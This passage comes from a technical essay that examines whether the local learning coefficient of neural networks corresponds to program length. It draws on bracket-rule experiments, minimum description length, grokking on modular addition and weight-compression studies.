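With more almost nested strings, all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. With more almost equal strings, more networks learned Nested than before. In both cases, the shift was towards the rule whose LLC had improved relative to the other's.

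Wang and Murfet designed the second dataset to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but it lowered both estimates. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation. Almost nested and almost equal strings both miss an equal count by exactly two, so they are about equally hard to classify by counting. Under the Nested rule, however, an almost nested string goes wrong only in its last two places, while an almost equal string usually goes wrong over a long stretch.

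The susceptibility may also point in the wrong direction, because it averages the old loss L, while the LLC on new data uses the new loss. Take a single weight w with average loss w² and an example whose loss is 3w². Giving this example more weight makes the new loss steeper, so the sampled weights stay closer to zero. The old loss then falls on average, which makes the susceptibility negative. But the LLC is still 1/2, because the new loss is steeper by the same factor that the average of w² falls.

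The same reasoning applies to any solution with exactly zero loss on every example. If each example's weight at most doubles or halves, the new loss is between half and twice the old one at every parameter value. The low-loss volumes then shrink with the same exponent, so λ doesn't change. Wang and Murfet's new datasets contain the same types of string as the original in different proportions, so both rules would keep their λ in this idealized case.

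The change was therefore probably in the estimate at the sampler's finite precision. With the settings used, γ = 500 and nβ = 100, the spring suppresses most of a direction's contribution if the loss rises along it as a · w² with a well below 2.5. Strings that are hard for a rule can make the loss steeper, so that more directions contribute to the estimate. The estimate is still useful because it changed along with what new networks learned. But the λ log n term doesn't justify that connection, because that term would stay the same.

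The retraining results can also be explained without volume. A network that checks nesting but overlooks a violation at the very end gets almost nested strings wrong, while a network that counts gets them right. Adding many such strings changes the gradients from the first step and could directly steer training towards counting. The agreement between the LLC and the learned rule is encouraging, but it could be a coincidence because there are only two new datasets.

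### Which bracket rule is shorter?

Equal-Count would be shorter as a program. It keeps a running total, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and checks that the total ends at zero. Nested does the same, but also checks at every step that the total hasn't gone below zero.

Most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count. If training favours solutions with a lower LLC, as Wang and Murfet propose, Equal-Count should have the lower LLC on that data, and the rule with the shorter program would also be the one with the lower LLC. But this inference assumes the theory that the experiment is meant to test. Initialization and data order also affect which rule a network learns, which weakens the inference further.

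The estimated LLC of the Nested networks rises when the training set contains more almost nested strings, although neither program gets longer. This shows more clearly that the LLC estimate is not simply the length of the rule. It describes the rule as one network implements it, on one mix of examples.

Which rule a network learns also depends on its architecture. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one-layer networks never learned Nested, probably because a network must compute a running total at every position and then combine the results, which takes more than one layer. Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers, but Nested in networks with two. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on such settings. Wang and Murfet's LLC estimates on the three datasets all come from three-layer networks, so they don't show whether the LLC would follow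 this reversal in two-layer networks.

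## Whether a lower coefficient means a shorter program

If the Fourier solution does have the lower coefficient, calling it the simpler algorithm still requires a link between λ and program length. The strongest argument for that link is that the λ log n term in the free energy is itself a code length. To leading order, it is the length of the description needed to specify a solution precisely enough for n examples, so if two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ takes fewer bits to specify. An algorithm's simplicity is usually measured by the length of its shortest program, so the lower λ would seem to identify the simpler algorithm.

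The part about writing down a solution is a theorem under certain conditions. But the theorem is about choosing weights for one particular network, and a program doesn't have to consist of weights.

### The code behind λ log n

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, scores a model by the length of a two-part message, in which one part describes the model and the other uses the model to describe the data. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extend the principle to singular models.

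1. The sender and the receiver agree on a network architecture and a tolerance ε. They draw up a finite list of predictors, such that anything the network can compute lies within ε of some entry.
2. They give each entry a code of length −log f, where f is the share of weight space that computes something within ε of that entry.
3. The sender names the entry closest to the best fit and then encodes the data with it.

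The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. A coarser list makes the data part longer, and a finer one spends bits on detail that n examples can't justify. Since the volume of good weights shrinks as ε^λ, naming the entry costs

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant

which is also the amount by which the whole message exceeds the best possible encoding of the data. Logarithms to base 2 give the length in bits.

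The toy losses show how the number of bits needed to specify a weight depends on the loss. With n = 1,024, a single weight between −1 and 1, and the loss w², the weights whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum fill 1/32 of the range. Specifying them therefore takes 5 bits, which is ½ · log₂ 1,024. For w⁴, they fill a larger share of the range, so 2.5 bits are enough. A weight with no effect on the loss needs no bits.

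Urdshals and colleagues designed the code to give short codewords to predictors that take up a lot of weight space, so whether a predictor counts as "simple" depends on the chosen network.

The theorem assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, and requires every outcome to have a probability above some fixed minimum. Modular addition violates the last condition because wrong answers have probability zero. A memorizing solution also represents the true answers only on the training pairs. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to grokking, but it serves as an analogy with good mathematical support.

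### Bit counts at p = 53

At p = 53, each answer takes log₂ 53 ≈ 5.73 bits to write down if the receiver already knows the question. The table compares the bits needed to write down the answers in several ways with the bits needed for a solution whose λ is 1,000.

| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 2,809 answers, as a list | 16,090 |
| The 1,124 training answers, as a list | 6,440 |
| The Python expression `lambda a,b:(a+b)%53` | 152 |
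| λ log₂ n for λ = 1,000 and n = 1,124 | 10,100 |

The Python expression has 19 characters of 8 bits each. A more compact language would need fewer bits, but a program in any language has to specify p, which takes about log₂ p bits.

A solution with λ = 1,000 takes more bits to describe than a list of the training answers. The two are equal at λ ≈ 635. An exact fit with independent output equations has a λ of about 29,800 on this training set, or about 302,000 bits, which is 47 times as many as the list. A network trained with squared error has to produce 53 numbers for each pair, and the formula adds ½ log₂ n, or 5.07 bits, for getting each of them right, while a list only records which of the 53 answers is correct.

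These conversions also leave out the constant in the code length, which can be as large as the λ log₂ n term with so few examples. For the loss aw², selecting the good weights takes ½ log₂ n + ½ log₂ a bits. With n = 1,124, that is 8.4 bits for a = 100 and 0.1 bits for a = 0.001. In both cases λ is 1/2, so λ log₂ n gives 5.07 bits.

The Fourier solution could have a shorter code than a memorizing solution at n = 1,124, even if impure waves give both the same exact coefficient, because the loss around the Fourier solution rises less steeply. The estimated LLC may reflect that difference, but one estimate measures only how fast the volume shrinks near a single tolerance. Calculating the code length would require adding up estimates at many temperatures, from a loose tolerance down to 1/n. None of the grokking studies covered here reports such a sum.

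### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between the LLC and compression on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. At each checkpoint they rounded every weight to one of n evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest n that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. They then compared this n with the estimated LLC.

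Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. Linear fits of this relationship over long stretches of training had an R² of at least 0.98, although the researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits. Other kinds of compression gave similar but less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but the curve for the largest model flattened late in training. The results for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

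The strong correlation supports the formula less than it might seem to, because both quantities grow during training and any other steadily growing quantity might also have fit well. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical number against the training step gives similar curves.

The formula also predicts something different from a straight line. If the loss may rise by ε, it gives

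bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of rounding values, so the formula makes that logarithm proportional to λ, whereas the fits use the number itself. Over a narrow range the two can be hard to tell apart. The absolute values don't match either. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, and a value of 500 in the smallest model would mean about 0.00004 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are unrealistically low and may be biased, so they make comparisons only within a single model.

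The derivation also has a problem. It matches the volume of a rounding cell to the volume of the low-loss region, but a cell with the right volume may not fit inside the region. For the loss w₁² in a two-parameter space, λ/d is 1/4, so the formula gives 2.5 bits per weight when ε = 1/1,024. However, rounding w₁ accurately enough takes about 5 bits, and a scheme that treats all weights alike must also use 5 bits for w₂. Reaching 2.5 bits per weight requires a code that assigns bits according to which directions are flat.

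The experiment is still useful because it checks LLC estimates against a different procedure. Within one model, weights with a higher estimate were harder to round. This is evidence about how much detail the weights need, but none of the compression methods searched for a shorter algorithm that computes the same function.

### Growth with p

The grokking results give a more direct test. The hackathon estimates of λ grew linearly with p for addition and roughly quadratically for random tables. This ranking is what we would expect if λ tracks program length, because for large p a program for addition is much shorter than a list of random answers. But the estimates for addition grew faster than program length. They more than doubled between p = 23 and p = 53, while the Python expression has 19 characters in both cases.

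The difference comes from the network's one-hot inputs, which require a separate weight for every possible a, so the Fourier solution has to store all p values of cos(2πka/p). A program can store just k and p and calculate each cosine when needed. In the network, the Fourier solution is still a table, though with on the order of p entries instead of the p² in a table of answers. The formula behind the entries doesn't lower the LLC, because each weight can move away from its cosine separately, and the loss rises when it does.

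Suppose we rename the numbers in the task for Gromov's network, applying one random permutation to the values of a, another to the values of b and a third to the answers. The task now looks like a meaningless table, but the network solves it just as well if its weights are permuted in the same way. Permuting the weights doesn't change volumes, so λ is exactly the same for the shuffled task. Training would also proceed in the same way, since the random starting weights have the same distribution in any order.

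But the shortest program gets longer, because it must now include the three permutations. Specifying one of the 53! possible orders takes about 231 bits, so three take about 690. The next table shows how the lengths grow. It uses λ = 2p, the theoretical minimum for a single frequency, and assumes training uses 40% of the pairs.

| Length in bits | p = 53 | p = 113 | p = 1,009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python expression for addition | 152 | 160 | 168 |
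| Three random permutations | 690 | 1,840 | 25,900 |
| λ log₂ n, with λ = 2p | 1,070 | 2,780 | 37,600 |
| List of all p² answers | 16,090 | 87,100 | 10.2 million |

The code length from λ grows at nearly the same rate as the number of bits needed to specify a permutation of the p symbols. This is reasonable for a network that isn't given the order of the numbers in advance, because it has to learn where each symbol belongs on the circle even when the labels are in their usual order. λ is the same for addition and its shuffled versions, although their program lengths differ.

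### One function, several coefficients

The estimate can also change when p and the program stay the same. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate rose with network width, although networks of every width learned to add correctly and one program describes them all. In the bracket experiments, the estimate for networks that check nesting changed with the mix of training strings, although the networks still followed the same rule.

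The learning coefficient λ also depends on the size of the training set. With N training pairs and a squared-error loss, λ can't exceed pN/2. On ten pairs, a Fourier solution for p = 53 has a λ of at most 265. Adding pairs can raise λ far above that without changing the weights or the algorithm they carry out.

The number of frequencies gives better support for linking the coefficient to program length. In the hackathon runs, the estimates hardly changed with the number of circuits. Each extra circuit would lengthen a full description of the network but not the shortest program for the function, so here the estimate behaves more like the length of the shortest program.

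All this fits a narrower interpretation, in which the LLC counts how many independent conditions the weights have to meet for a given architecture and training set. A condition counts for less if violating it slightly barely raises the loss. A solution with few such conditions often has a short program, but it doesn't have to.

A one-parameter model shows that a lower learning coefficient λ need not mean a shorter program. Let the model's output be 0.7318 + θ³, whatever the input. If the target is 0.7318, the loss is θ⁶ and λ is 1/6. If the target is 0, the best θ is about −0.90, where the output has a nonzero derivative with respect to θ, so λ is 1/2. The number 0 has a shorter description than 0.7318 but a higher coefficient, only because of how the model uses its parameter. In a discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a critic and a defender of the theory agreed that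 the LLC and program length may measure different things, but disagreed about how much this matters.

Researchers have also computed learning coefficients for programs. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules, and letting each entry of the table be uncertain makes its code continuous. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) sketches how the learning coefficient λ relates to program length in this setting, where length depends on the number of states and symbols the machine uses. A machine that uses fewer of them leaves more table entries unused, and these can vary freely, which lowers λ.

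*Programs as Singularities* (2025) adds that a program's λ depends on its robustness to errors as well as its length. If a machine corrects errors while it runs, small errors in its code have almost no effect on the output. The leading terms in the expansion of the loss then vanish, as they do for w⁴, and this limits how high λ can be. Error correction usually takes extra rules, so a longer program can have a lower coefficient than a shorter one.

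### File size during grokking

One can also estimate a network's complexity without the LLC, by compressing its weights into as small a file as possible. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* for transformers trained on four operations modulo 113. They trained on 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication and on 30% for subtraction and division.

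Saving the weights and running a compression program on them reveals almost nothing, because most of the file is random detail left over from initialization and training. The researchers therefore removed as much detail as the network could spare:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a lower-rank approximation, if that takes fewer numbers.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than 1.
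4. Compress the result with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the size.

A search over the degree of approximation and the grid spacing finds the smallest file that passes the check. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression.

The low-rank step works well on the Fourier solution. A rank-10 approximation of the output matrix in Nanda and colleagues' transformer needs only 10 · (512 + 113) = 6,250 numbers, instead of 57,856.

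In networks trained with regularization, the file size rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized. Other limits on the change in loss gave a similar pattern. Networks without regularization never generalized, and their files generally stayed large until the end of training. The file-size curves resemble the LLC curves of Cullen and colleagues.

The networks without regularization still had memorizing solutions at the end of training on the same task, which the LLC studies of modular addition lack. Their files were larger than those of the networks that generalized. This supports the view that a memorizing solution needs more information in its weights, unless the regularization itself caused the difference.

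It may partly come from there. DeMoss and colleagues describe the capacity of a single weight as

log(range/precision)

so at a fixed precision, halving the range of a weight saves one bit. The grid spacing can adapt, and if all the weights shrink by the same factor, a finer grid gives the same file as before. File size is therefore less directly tied to the weight norm than an LLC estimate with a fixed γ. But weight decay doesn't shrink all weights equally. It pushes those that the network doesn't need towards zero, where they round to zero and cost almost nothing. Without weight decay, some of that leftover detail stays in the file, whatever solution the network has learned.

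DeMoss and colleagues argue that a small norm is only one way for a network to be simple, and their rank measurements support this. They computed each matrix's effective rank from the relative sizes of its singular values, so shrinking the whole matrix doesn't change it. The effective rank fell when the regularized networks generalized and stayed close to its maximum in the others. The networks therefore changed in more than scale, although weight decay can also encourage low rank.

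The drop in file size also depends on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall in size disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay. The result for the task that most LLC studies use therefore depends on the low-rank step. Training networks on random answers with the same weight decay and comparing their files could separate memorization from a lack of regularization, but the study has no such control.

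In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out the effect of shrinking weights. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by value, so shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor doesn't change the groups. They divided the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks and estimated each block's complexity from how often small, randomly chosen Turing machines produce it, counting blocks produced more often as simpler. The total complexity stayed high during memorization, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000.

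This is further evidence that grokking reorganizes the weights as well as shrinking them. However, the score has a weakness as a measure of program length because it depends on which weights lie next to each other. Reordering the hidden units would change the score without affecting what the network computes. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether a network with only four values per layer would still work, so the score may describe a pattern in the weights rather than a usable version of the solution.

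File size has the same limitation as the LLC. A rank-10 approximation still needs ten numbers for each possible answer, and bzip2 compresses repeated strings, so it can't replace a column of cosines with a formula. DeMoss and colleagues used only one value of p, but files of this kind should also grow at least linearly with p. File size is therefore a loose upper bound on program length. It supports the claim that the general solution needs less detail in its weights, but doesn't confirm that λ measures program length.

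A connection to the weight norm isn't always a flaw, because the norm can be closely related to program length in the right architecture. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves this for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and have fixed-precision weights. The smallest weight norm with which such a network can compute a function is asymptotically equivalent to the length of the function's shortest program divided by the logarithm of that length. The result doesn't cover the networks that grok modular addition, because they run through their layers only once.

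### Program length depends on the language too

A defender of the code-length argument can reply that an algorithm's length also depends on the programming language it is written in. But if a language is general enough to run any program, one can write an interpreter in it for any other language. Program lengths in the two languages then differ by at most the length of an interpreter, which doesn't depend on the program. On this view, a network architecture is another language, and λ log n is the length of a solution in that language.

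In the table above, the gap between the length of the Python expression and λ log₂ n grows from about 900 bits at p = 53 to about 37,000 bits at p = 1,009. A fixed interpreter adds the same number of bits at every p, so this defence cannot explain the growth.

The defender could correctly answer that networks for p = 53 and p = 1,009 are different networks, and so different languages, each with its own constant. But a constant that may change with p can account for any mismatch, so the guarantee no longer constrains how program length grows.

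The guarantee also requires both languages to be able to run an interpreter. *From SLT to AIT*, a blog post from the company Goodfire AI, examines this requirement for Bayesian learning with neural networks. It measures a predictor by the number of bits needed to single out the weights that reproduce its outputs on all possible inputs, up to a tolerance. It then examines whether a short program implies a small number of bits, and vice versa.

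A conventional computer can simulate a network, so a short description in weight space should give a short program. Suppose good weights fill a fraction f of weight space. A program can generate random-looking weights in a fixed order and use the first set that works. This should take about 1/f attempts, and recording that attempt's number takes about −log₂ f bits. The program also has to describe the architecture, which adds a constant for any given network.

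The reverse would require the network to simulate a computer, which is unlikely for arbitrary architectures, according to the post. For example, a family of polynomials has adjustable parameters but can't run programs, and neither can a network with one hidden layer that adds, squares and adds again. Recurrent networks are more promising because they reuse their weights at every step. Another post, *Proof idea*, sketches an argument that Bayesian learning with them is equivalent to learning over programs with limited length, time and memory. But *From SLT to AIT* reports that a proof turned out to be harder than expected, even for transformers that can write out intermediate steps.

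For the networks that grok, the learning coefficient therefore gives only an upper bound on program length. A low coefficient implies a fairly short program, but the converse doesn't hold, and comparing two upper bounds doesn't show which program is shorter. At p = 53, the bound from λ = 2p is about seven times the length of the Python expression, while the bound for an exact memorizing fit with independent equations is 47 times the length of the list of training answers. The bounds put these two programs in the right order, but we know that only because both programs have been written down.

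A different architecture might make the coefficient track program length more closely. A network that read a and b as binary digits and applied the same layers to each digit could reuse one set of weights for addition of any length, much as a program reuses a loop. Its coefficient might grow much more slowly with p. The coefficient would also be higher for the shuffled version of the task than for ordinary addition, whereas in a network with one-hot inputs λ is the same for both.
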